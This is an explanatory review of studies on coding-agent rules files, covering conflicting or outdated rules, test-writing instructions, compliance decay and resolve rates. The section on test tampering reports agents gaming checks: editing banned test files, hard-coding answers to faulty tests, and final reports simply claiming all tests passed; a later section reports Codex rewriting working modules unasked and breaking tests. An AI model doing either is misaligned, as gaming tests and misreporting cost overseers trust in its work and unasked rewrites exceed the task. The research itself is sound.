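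A smell isn't necessarily a defect. The 200-line limit is Anthropic's rule of thumb, and a file with a single commit may have been right the first time. The model that looked for lint leakage received only the rules file, so some of the 58 projects it counted may not have had a linter enforcing those rules. Telling an agent a linter's line limit in advance might also save it a failed check. The study ran no agents, so it can't show which smells cause problems.

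Some rules files contradict themselves. The inkline project's file had an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and a later one to create them in `packages/components`. Sun and colleagues found a file that required component names in camelCase, which starts with a small letter, and then in PascalCase, which starts with a capital, with `AuthWizard` as the example both times. In the 100 popular projects, 81% of the files flagged for conflicts had 200 lines or more, which fits with developers adding new rules without removing old ones.

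Rules can also conflict across files. Of the popular repositories with rules files in Shanto and colleagues' sample, 42% had files in more than one format. The researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different files and found divergent guidance in 16% of them. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md specified Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md specified a rival program, Biome. Claude Code and Codex each load only one of the two files, so neither agent encounters the contradiction, and two developers using different tools would get differently formatted code.

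Some teams avoid this problem by keeping the rules in one place. Galster and colleagues found 301 cases in which CLAUDE.md did little more than point to AGENTS.md.

### Statements that don't match the code

Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 rules files from 3,346 projects with the code they describe. They first checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders. A program could not find 5.3% of them, but many of those were only examples or placeholders. After reading a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of the mentions were wrong, a rate similar to the 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs, which introduce the projects to human readers. About half of the errors had been there from the start, such as folders that a team had planned but never created.

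Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian found 184 such rules in 115 projects and wrote a program to search the code for violations. They confirmed that 33 of the rules, or 18%, were already broken on the day someone wrote them. The true share is probably higher, since the program missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first rules file.

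One file said not to use Go's standard JSON library in "business code", but that code used it in 107 places. Another banned MUI, a library of interface components, and added that the team was "actively removing it". The code used MUI 132 times when the team wrote that rule and 74 times at the end of the study. Both rules seem to describe the code a team wants to have, but only the second explains why the existing code still uses the banned library.

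An agent working on either project has the rule in its context, along with any old code it opens that breaks the rule. It would take experiments to find out how agents act when the rules file no longer matches the code. The old code can also mislead anyone measuring compliance, because a check of the whole project would count all 107 uses of the JSON library as violations, even if every change since the rule was written had followed it.

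## Experiments that tell agents to write tests

Instructions to write tests are convenient to experiment with because testing is the most common topic in rules files and a short program can count how often an agent creates a test file. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which agents worked on the same tasks with different instructions about tests.

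The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs its own tests, which the agent doesn't see, to check whether the issue is resolved. All the agents used Mini-SWE-Agent, a small research harness that gives the model only a command line. Its standard prompt has one line about testing: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." The model decides whether that calls for a new test file.

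### Habits under the standard prompt

Chen and colleagues first looked at six models with the standard prompt.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

All six models received the same prompt, so the differences come from their default behavior. A rule asking for a test file could have made little difference to Kimi K2 Thinking.

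GPT-5.2 may well have tested its work without leaving a file. The count includes only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. It leaves out checks typed directly into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests.

Models that wrote test files more often did not solve more issues, and each model wrote them at similar rates on the issues it solved and those it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote them for 85% of the issues it solved and 80% of those it didn't. When agents wrote test files, they ran them more often on issues they failed to solve (6.5 times on average, against 4.8 on issues they solved), probably because hard issues take more attempts.

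### Switching the habit on and off

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of the models and ran all 500 tasks again. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs, separate from the project's existing tests. They removed the line about edge cases from the prompt for Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, and told both models not to write any new test files or scripts.

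They report how often each model switched its behaviour as a share of all 500 tasks, but a model can't start writing a test file on a task where it already wrote one. Gemini 3 Pro wrote one on 310 tasks under the standard prompt, and it switched on 184 of the remaining 190. The table gives switches as a share of all tasks and as a share of tasks where the model could switch. It also gives the compliance rate, which includes tasks where the model already behaved as instructed.

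| Model | Instruction | Switched, of all 500 tasks | Switched, where a switch was possible | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 466 of 488 (95.5%) | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 184 of 190 (96.8%) | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 340 of 488 (69.7%) | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 373 of 442 (84.4%) | 85.4% |

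Gemini 3 Pro responded least to its instruction in the reported figures but most in the corrected ones, which also show that both models told to write tests did so almost every time.

The two bans worked less well, but no model received both instructions, so the results don't show that negative rules are harder to follow. Gemini 3 Pro also had an advantage, since its prompt repeated the instruction after each action. Habit alone doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 had almost never written test files and still complied 95.6% of the time. The figures for the bans may also overstate compliance, because the instruction ruled out scripts too, and the count would miss a new script with a name like `reproduce.py`.

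Each model ran once per task and prompt, and for three of the four models the two sets of runs used different releases of the harness. Chen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone. But GPT-5.2 used the same release both times, and the share of its tasks with a test file rose from 2.4% to 95.6%. A change that large is hard to explain by anything other than the instruction.

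### Similar success at a different cost

The number of resolved issues changed little. GPT-5.2 resolved 359 with either prompt, Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 to 366, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner from 300 to 291 and Kimi K2 Thinking from 317 to 304. None of these changes is statistically significant, but the prompts may still differ in effect. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

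GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. With one run per prompt, chance could account for much of that. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner's results weakly suggest that test files helped. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing them, it failed 49 issues that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed, while its results on the other tasks improved. This subset was picked out after the fact, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

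Token use changed much more. When told to write test files, GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output tokens and read 9% more input tokens per task. When told not to, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 33% fewer. Gemini 3 Pro's token use did not change significantly, perhaps because it already wrote test files for most tasks.

A team could conclude that a rule requiring tests costs money and fixes no more bugs. The reply is that these were bug-fixing tasks, graded once by hidden tests. Teams keep tests largely to catch later changes that break a repair, and in this benchmark nobody touches the code again after the agent submits it. A good test that stays in the project earns nothing there. The experiment measures whether writing tests helps an agent with its current repair, and leaves the later value of those tests unmeasured. (Whether agents include tests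 in real pull requests is a separate question, for the evidence from real commits.)

### Test files that check very little

A test normally contains assertions, which are statements that stop the program with an error if a condition is false. Chen and colleagues examined about 8,000 test files that five of the models wrote under the standard prompt. The files contained 8,796 assertions, or roughly one per file, and 44,196 statements that print a value, such as the result of a function. Every model wrote more of these print statements than assertions, on both solved and unsolved issues.

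In the invoice example, an agent could create `test_invoice.py`, have it print the total of a €200 invoice with a 10% discount, see "180" in the output and move on. The file would satisfy a rule that requires a new test file, and a program that looks for one would find it. If someone later breaks the discount code, the script prints "200" but still finishes without an error, so the project's automatic test run reports no failure.

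These counts mean that the number of test files is a poor measure of how much an agent's tests check. Printing values is still a sensible way for an agent to find out what code does, and nobody had asked these agents for lasting tests. The counts don't cover the files that GPT-5.2 wrote when told to write tests, which may have contained more assertions.

An assertion can also check for the wrong thing. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that language models had written for short Python tasks and had five models write tests for them. A test counted as catching a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a new conversation where the model got only the task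 description.

Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so a team that measured only coverage would not have noticed the difference. The difference probably arises because a model with the code in its context bases the expected results on what the code does instead of what the task requires.

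### Asking for the test first

One remedy is to demand the test before the repair, so that the agent can watch it fail on the old code.

The default prompt of SWE-agent, a larger research harness, sets out a four-step plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and validate the change with tests. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs with eight versions of this plan and four models. With the standard plan, every model except Devstral-small, a small model specialized in coding, tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. GPT-5 mini skipped it mainly on easy issues, where the bug report already made the cause clear. When DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 did write the test, they often wrote it before looking through the project.

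When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction step from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still carried it out in many runs. When the researchers moved the step after the repair, Devstral-small kept writing the test first. Much of Devstral-small's compliance with the standard plan therefore probably comes from training. Repeating the plan every five steps improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the other models' about the same, but all four resolved more issues.

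The plan helped overall, since all four models resolved fewer issues without it. But each model solved some issues only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues inspected these cases and found that, under the plan, the agent had written an incorrect test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing its repair to satisfy that test, whereas without the plan it skipped the test and fixed the bug. They add that the models may have seen some of the fixes in training, which would make skipping the test look better than it is.

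Test-first instructions seem to do harm in *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026), which tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a model small enough for a home computer, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model resolved 31 issues with or without instructions to write tests first, but the share of previously passing tests that its changes broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94% with the instructions. When the agent also got a list of the existing tests related to each source file, the share fell to 1.82%, and it resolved 29 issues.

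The rise is much less solid than it looks:

- The instructions led to 237 more broken tests. Two tasks from the web framework Django account for 251, and on both of them the agent without the instructions had submitted no change at all, so it had no chance to break anything.
- The number of changes that broke at least one test was about the same, 26 of 86 without the instructions and 25 of 75 with them.
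- Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they warn that larger models may behave differently.

They also measured what the agent's changes broke, but not how often it wrote a test first. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) insist on that distinction in their survey of the field, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*: an agent can have a test-first procedure in its context without following it, and can follow it without benefiting.

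Other experiments favour writing tests first. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a prompt that asked for tests before the final code beat four other prompts that make a model reason before coding. This held for all three models, but the problems were single functions, with no surrounding project to break. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested three workflows for building web applications. These workflows are more than a rule in a prompt, because the surrounding software organizes the testing. With Anthropic's Sonnet, they raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. With Qwen3.5, one brought a small gain that was not significant and the other two slightly lowered accuracy, because the model misjudged test results and then tried to fix code that already worked. Writing tests first therefore seems to improve accuracy when the model can write a correct test and interpret its result, and to reduce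 it otherwise.

### Telling agents not to tamper with tests

An agent that has to make all tests pass can change the tests instead of the code, so teams often forbid editing the tests. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested such a ban on seven recent models with 20 small Python tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, a function had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent had to implement the specification and was not allowed to modify the test file, but it knew that the task counted as accepted when all tests passed.

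Agents edited the test file in 27 of 840 runs, so they followed the literal rule about 97% of the time. In another 440 runs, they left the file alone but changed their own code until the faulty test passed, sometimes by returning the expected answer for exactly the input in that test. Ozer and Nti count both as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did either, while the other five models did one or the other in 65% to 100% of their runs. In almost all of these runs, the agent mentioned the contradiction in its reasoning, but it explained the contradiction clearly in only 30% of the final reports. In many reports, it simply stated that all tests passed.

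"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this behavior, because the instructions named two goals without ranking them. Ozer and Nti later added that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that the agent should leave such a test failing and report the conflict. With that addition, the five models cheated in none of 280 runs, compared with 88% of the matching runs without it. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

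Earlier models were just as sensitive to wording on small tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried four prompts on 103 short programming problems with contradictory tests. All four prompts included the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 passed the impossible tests more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape its code around the tests. It cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

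Wording helped much less in real projects. On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The Claude models in that study mostly edited the tests despite the ban. GPT-5 also found ways around them, such as creating an object that counted as equal to any text a test compared it with. Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let the agent end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed far less. Ozer and Nti tested newer models, but on single functions, so their perfect result may not carry over to large projects either.

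A ban on changing tests can also conflict with a rule that requires new ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on Django whose instructions included "DON'T have to modify the testing logic or any of the tests". The agent created and ran a separate test file. The paper lists this as a change to the tests despite a constraint, but "don't have to" can also mean that changing them is optional, and the new file left every existing test unchanged. The rules "Add a test for every changed function" and "Do not modify the tests" create a similar problem when used together, because an agent can't tell from them whether it may add a new test to an existing test file.

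## Experiments on when agents follow or drop a rule

It is hard to measure whether agents obey rules about tests, because agents often write tests without being told to and the rules can be read in several ways. McMillan avoided both problems by giving Claude Code a trivial rule that no agent would follow by accident. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, in which the agent wrote or changed 16,050 functions. McMillan also varied the rules file itself, which tested some of the common advice about writing these files.

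### A rule with one reading

The rule required the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. The stated reason was that an internal auditing system needed it. After each session, a program compared the project with its earlier state to find the functions the agent had added or changed, then checked whether the body of each began with exactly that comment.

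The marker is an unusually clean measure of whether agents follow the rule. It is either present or absent, and the rule applies to every coding task and is too simple to misunderstand. Agents never wrote the marker in sessions without the rule, so every marker in the sessions that had it is due to the rule.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) separates obedience from habit better than most studies by singling out the rules that go against what models do unprompted. It tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with many rules each. The models followed 72% to 86% of all rules, but every model did worse on the rules that opposed its habits. The gap averaged 5.8 percentage points, and 13.1 points among rules that a program could check. A language model judged most of the other rules, and its verdicts matched those of a different judge only 62% of the time. Models broke rules that forbid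 or cap something no more often than rules that require something (21% versus 24%).

The marker's simplicity also makes it a narrow measure. Unlike writing a test, adding a comment takes no judgement or extra work once the main job is done. McMillan therefore doesn't expect the compliance rates to carry over to other rules, though the way compliance changes during a session might.

### Length, position and other files

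Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small TypeScript web project. With the rule in CLAUDE.md, the agent marked about 60% to 68% of its functions, depending on how McMillan arranged the file. The table shows the four features that varied.

| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
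| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. That could mean that a feature has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To distinguish between these, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results for length are about ten times as likely if length has no effect as if it has one, and the results for the contradictory rule are about nineteen times as likely if that rule has no effect. This is positive evidence that neither feature affects compliance. However, the Bayes factor for length tests only for a steady rise or fall, and compliance rose and then dipped.

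The null results for the rule's position and the number of files have no such support. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of 12 points. The same is true of the two subfolder files, where compliance was 6.0 points lower. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects larger than about six points is therefore too strong.

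These results show no loss of adherence up to 500 lines, so they don't support Anthropic's 200-line limit. They are compatible with the earlier evidence that each rule is followed less reliably as more rules are added, because McMillan varied the amount of text around the rule, not the number of rules each function had to satisfy. A 250-line file is only two or three thousand tokens long, far shorter than the texts in which researchers have found position effects.

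The contradictory rule banned comments inside function bodies, except for documentation. If Claude had picked one of the two rules at random, compliance should have fallen sharply. It did not, possibly because the marker rule was more specific and included a reason, so the agent could treat it as an exception to the general ban. McMillan notes that contradictory rules with more similar wording might have had an effect.

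### Differences between tasks

Compliance depended much more on the task than on the file.

| Task | Functions per session | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Add an address that reports whether the server is running | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Create a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Restructure the existing layout with a sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |

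The sidebar and dashboard tasks involved similar numbers of functions, but compliance was 26 points lower on the sidebar task. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code, so agents may forget rules more easily when they edit than when they write from scratch. An agent that changes one line in the middle of an old function has to go back to the top to add the marker, and none of the surrounding functions has one. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and McMillan warns against drawing a general conclusion from a single pair.

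Percentages per function also don't show how rarely the agent followed the rule throughout the larger tasks. Of the 1,150 sessions with a rules file on the main project, 756 had at least one unmarked function. At most 82 of these sessions were on the two small tasks, because only 82 functions in those tasks lacked the marker. The agent therefore broke the rule at least once in at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks (about 98%), even though it marked 62% of the functions in them.

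Compliance also varied with the project and the model. With the same file, it was 56.7% on Umami, a larger analytics application. Claude Opus 4.6, the more capable model, reached only 54.9% on the main project. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let the model reason before acting, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. It also asked a question instead of writing any code in 38 of its 150 sessions. Current models are newer than these and may well do better.

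### The decline within a session

The largest effect McMillan found was that the agent became less likely to include the marker as it wrote more functions in a session. Each additional function had about 5.6% lower odds of carrying the marker (an odds ratio of 0.944). At that rate, a compliance rate of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, would fall to about 63%, or odds of about 1.7 to 1, ten functions later.

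McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication, though it recurred in the same direction on Umami and with Opus 4.6.

The trend also differed widely between tasks. In the dashboard task, the odds ratio was 0.831 per function, which would lower compliance from 75% to about 32% over ten functions. In the sidebar task, the odds ratio was 0.955, which would lower compliance from 75% to about 65%. In the login task, compliance dipped early and then recovered, with no overall decline.

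In sessions with an omission, the first one typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still marked 55% of the functions after it, so it had not simply forgotten the rule. Early omissions and a slow drift could have different causes, and the average combines them.

One possible cause of the decline is that agents write different kinds of function at different stages. In the dashboard task, compliance in files for components (reusable parts of a page) fell from 98% for the first three functions to 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that. Compliance stayed high throughout in files for whole pages and layouts. A changing mix of files can't explain the fall within component files, but later functions may also be shorter or sit further down in a file. McMillan couldn't separate these differences from the effect of order because the agent chose the order in which it wrote the functions.

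Another experiment found no decline over much longer sessions. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, stated 16 rules once in a document, then gave an agent 24 to 96 unrelated programming tasks, one at a time. In seven trials, the agent followed every rule in every task without opening the document again, while its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. Distance from the rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline McMillan found. It may matter that this agent received its work in small separate tasks, whereas McMillan's agents wrote all their functions for a single request.

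McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the session, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Rules lost in a summary

McMillan's agents each handled one request, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a harness compacts a long conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined this in recordings of real coding sessions and used a language model to judge which of the user's constraints were still in the next summary. About 81% of the constraints were still there. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A rule such as "Add a test for every changed function" belongs to the group that disappeared more often.

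The losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a dropped rule. If each summary kept 81% of the remaining constraints, about 53% would survive three summaries. In a separate test with three rules, the summaries lost them even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that summaries kept about 90% of side constraints when the context was short and fewer as it grew. Constraints stated close to the point of compaction survived more often. Stating them explicitly and with emphasis helped only to a limited extent. Claude Code's main rules file avoids these losses because the harness reloads it.

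### Following a rule that is out of date

An agent can also fail by following a rule it should have ignored, which is counted as a success in a compliance rate. Rules files are often not updated when the code changes. At Supabase, which makes a platform for building applications, a file for agents still listed React 18 as the dashboard's version for 13 days after the team moved to React 19.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used Python's logging library. Each project came with a request for a new feature that involved four or five such choices. The projects included both versions of every pair, with each convention sometimes in the rules file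 and sometimes in the code, so a model's own preference for one convention could not explain the results.

Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project four times, twice with an extra sentence about conflicts and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86% of its choices. Codex pointed it out in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, it replaced `Column`, a list of named values, with plain strings, as the file prescribed, and the original tests failed because they relied on `Column`.

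Whether following the file was a mistake depends on whether the file was out of date, which the agents couldn't know. Xu and Wu had decided that it was, but a real team might write a rule because its code doesn't follow it yet, as some of the rules in Ghimire and Damian's sample suggest. Given that uncertainty, it is defensible to follow the file in new code and report the conflict, as Claude Code did, but much harder to defend rewriting working modules without mentioning the conflict.

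An outdated rule can be worse than no rule. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues scored 3,385 choices agents made between a better and a worse way of writing code. One choice was whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. The existing code always used the better way. Agents chose the better way every time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse way.

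### Why the file wins over the code

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how models rank sources. The rules file arrives as a user message and the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower than user messages. If this is right, agents should follow the file even after noticing that the code conflicts with it, and an instruction that favours the code should reverse the result.

To test the second prediction, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal rules file. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, Codex no longer rewrote any modules, and all tests passed.

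Both predictions came true, but they also follow from a simpler explanation. The agent may assume that the file describes what the team wants and that the code hasn't yet been updated to match. Such an agent would also notice the conflict, follow the file, and change course once told that the code takes precedence. In one reply, Claude Code described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, which fits this explanation.

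Other experiments are a harder test of the explanation:

- Mohammadi and colleagues put their standard in a file called STYLE.md, which Claude Code doesn't load on its own. The agents presumably had to open it, so the standard and the code both arrived as tool output. Agents still followed the standard on every contested choice in all 39 trials of a related experiment. An appendix mentions, however, that tasks in an early version told the agent to reread the standard. If the later tasks did the same, the request itself gave the standard extra authority.
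- Huang and colleagues gave nine older models pairs of conflicting rules from different sources. Project files tied with system prompts and user requests for the highest priority, ahead of descriptions of tools and skills. This confirms that models give project files a lot of weight, but a strict ranking would have put the system prompt first. The test used only four conflicts and didn't include existing code as a source.
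- *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found that existing code wins by default when it conflicts with the intent of a new task. In open-source projects, adding a written rule that the harness loads raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. The task also reaches the model as an instruction, so rank alone doesn't easily explain why code beats it.

Xu and Wu's data also contain exceptions. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time when the conflict was about how to store money or configuration settings, even though it received the file in the same way as in the other cases.

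More likely, an explicit rule outweighs a pattern the agent has to infer from examples, and delivering the rule as an instruction gives it more weight still. A direct test would put the same outdated rule in a rules file in some runs and in an ordinary project file in others, without asking the agent to read it, but none of these experiments did that.

The cause matters less to a team that only wants the extra sentence to work, but the sentence could lead agents to keep copying code that needs to change. Xu and Wu tested it only in projects where the file was outdated. Suppose a team adds "Add a test for every changed function" because most of its old functions have no tests. An agent that gives precedence to existing code could take the missing tests as the project's convention and not write any.

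### Outdated commands and paths

A wrong convention in an instruction file ends up in the finished code, where a reviewer can find it, but a wrong path or command may leave no trace there because the agent hits an error and works around it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three outdated lines from real projects. In 732 runs, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix small bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed.

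Agents followed an outdated line only when the task called for what it described:

- A command for running tests named a folder that no longer existed. Every bug fix ended with running the tests, and agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs.
- A procedure for adding a component pointed to an old folder. Agents used it in 55 of 80 runs, mostly when the bug report was vague about where the problem was.
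- A line gave the wrong location for a file that none of the tasks required. Agents never used it in 84 runs.

Sonnet sometimes searched the old folder even when the bug report named the correct module. Agents almost never mentioned where the path came from, so a developer reading the trajectory would have had trouble tracing the search to the rules file.

The test command found no tests and stopped with an error, but the agents had shortened its output by passing it through a second program. That program finished normally, so Claude Code recorded the whole command as a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the repair ran no tests. A count of how often agents run the documented test command would have included these runs as compliant.

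Agents usually found the right folder within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run. With the outdated test command, Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8, but this comparison was exploratory, and Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. Removing the command didn't save Sonnet any calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. After the outdated procedure was removed, agents still guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. No agent used an old path when the line was correct.

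No agent edited a rules file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have read the same outdated line. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the mismatch, and none of those reports suggested correcting the file, though nobody had asked the agents to maintain it. Claude Code now has a separate command for maintaining rules files. It looks for missing files, missing commands and contradictory rules, then proposes changes for the developer to approve. A program can easily detect a missing path, but when a convention in the file differs from the code, someone on the team still has to decide which is out of date.

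## Experiments on whether rules files improve the code

An agent can follow a rule perfectly without writing better code. If a project requires two-space indentation, an agent that follows the rule will write tidier files, but the indentation won't affect whether the program passes tests of its behaviour. Most experiments still measure the value of rules files by comparing the resolve rate with and without the file. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to write test files, it complied almost every time but resolved exactly as many issues as before.

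### Rules files from real projects

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 138 new tasks for the comparison in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* because the well-known projects in older benchmarks had no rules files. They drew the tasks from 5,694 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 lesser-known Python projects, and each task came from a project whose developers had added a rules file. A language model wrote the task descriptions and most of the tests, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects.

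Four pairs of agent and model attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each pair attempted every task once without a rules file and once with a file that the agent's own setup command had generated from the code. On the 138 new tasks, each pair also made one attempt with the developers' rules file.

| Rules file | Tasks | Change in resolve rate | p-value | Change in cost |
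|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated | 138 new tasks | −2.0 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' own | 138 new tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in resolve rate is statistically significant. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but one result at that level among four comparisons is weak evidence. The p-value for the change in resolve rate with the developers' files implies a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six.

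The agents acted on the files. They ran more tests, and they searched and read more of the project. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages and running programs, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of this difference may come from the projects themselves, because a file that mentions uv usually belongs to a project that uses it. But agents also used uv more often with a rules file than without one, so the files account for at least some of the difference.

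Failure to follow the rules therefore doesn't explain why the resolve rate stayed flat. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the additional instructions make tasks harder. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (text a model produces to work through a problem before acting), though GPT-5.1 mini used only 2% more.

Overviews of the project's layout didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Agents with a rules file took about as many steps as those without one to reach a file that the real fix had changed, and GPT-5.1 mini took more. It searched for the rules file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

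Gloaguen and colleagues advise teams to leave out generated files for now and to limit handwritten ones to requirements that aren't already in the README. That seems sensible, but the resolve rate misses much of why teams write these files. If a team wants everyone to use uv, an agent that starts using it is more useful to that team even if it resolves the same number of issues.

### Random rules that seemed to help

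Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that rules files produced a gain, and that rules picked at random produced as large a gain as those curated by experts. They collected 679 rules files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers used 1,500 of those runs to choose the tasks. The agent attempted each of the 500 tasks three times without rules, and the researchers kept the 58 that it solved once or twice. They then ran the agent on those 58 with seven kinds of rules file and with none.

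| Rules file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Expert rules | 63.8% |
| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong kind of software | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right kind of software | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files already written as CLAUDE.md | 56.9% |

With random or expert rules, the agent solved 37 of the 58 tasks in the subset instead of 29, a gain of 13.8 percentage points. Because the subset contains only tasks on which the agent was inconsistent, an effect is easier to detect there and looks larger. If the rules made no difference to the other 442 tasks, the gain across all 500 would be 1.6 points.

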